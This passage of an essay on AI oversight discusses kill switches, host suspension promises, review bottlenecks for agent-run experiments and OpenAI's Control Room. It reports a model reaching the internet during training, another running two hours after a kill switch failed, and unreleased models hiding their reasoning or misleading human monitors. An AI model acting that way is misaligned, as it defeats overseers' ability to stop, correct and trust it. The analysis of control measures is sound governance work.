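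Both promises therefore have limits. The company judges whether the evidence is convincing, and its decision may not take effect for every customer. It could reduce the second problem by contractually requiring each host to suspend a model within, say, an hour of receiving notice, and by rehearsing this before an emergency. A safety lead would then need the authority to send the notice herself. If a host refused, the company would still need a court or a regulator to compel it.

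Stopping a service that people already use also does some harm. A hospital that has built its appointment system around a model may have no substitute ready when the company withdraws it. Computer Weekly reported that after Anthropic suspended its two models in June, British politicians worried about their country's reliance on American technology. The later a stop comes, the more people outside the company it harms, which is a further reason to settle disputes before launch.

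Machines can also act faster than people can intervene. When an OpenAI model reached the internet during training on 20 September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) mentions an incident on the same date in which an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Fladgate does not name the company, but if it was the same incident, staff knew about the problem long before they could end it.

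OpenAI's Control Room is meant to shorten that interval. It takes 35 seconds to stop a model because the system stores permissions temporarily, and the company is trying to reduce this delay to zero, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside the system, which Control Room could not stop.

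A faster stop switch does not speed up reviews. Suppose AI agents propose 30 experiments a day and the safety staff can assess 20. After 20 working days, 200 experiments have not been reviewed. If experiments must wait for approval, the reviewers set the pace of all research and their colleagues will press them to hurry. If experiments can go ahead unless a reviewer objects, a third of them run without a review. The company can hire more reviewers, examine only the riskiest experiments or automate part of the review.

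In 2025, OpenAI faced reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, and OpenAI's Heidecke replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automated reviews can keep up with automated research, but a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model it checks. Some unreleased models have also hidden how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations for human monitors, according to the Axios report relayed by IBTimes UK. Even a safety lead with every power in the table would have no reason to stop a release if the evidence she saw showed no problems.

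OpenAI has warned that people may struggle to monitor or direct AI development as models do more of the research, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A company can respond by limiting how many experiments its agents may start before a person reviews the last batch. The company would then lose some of the speed it uses the agents for, and a competitor without such a limit would gain on it.
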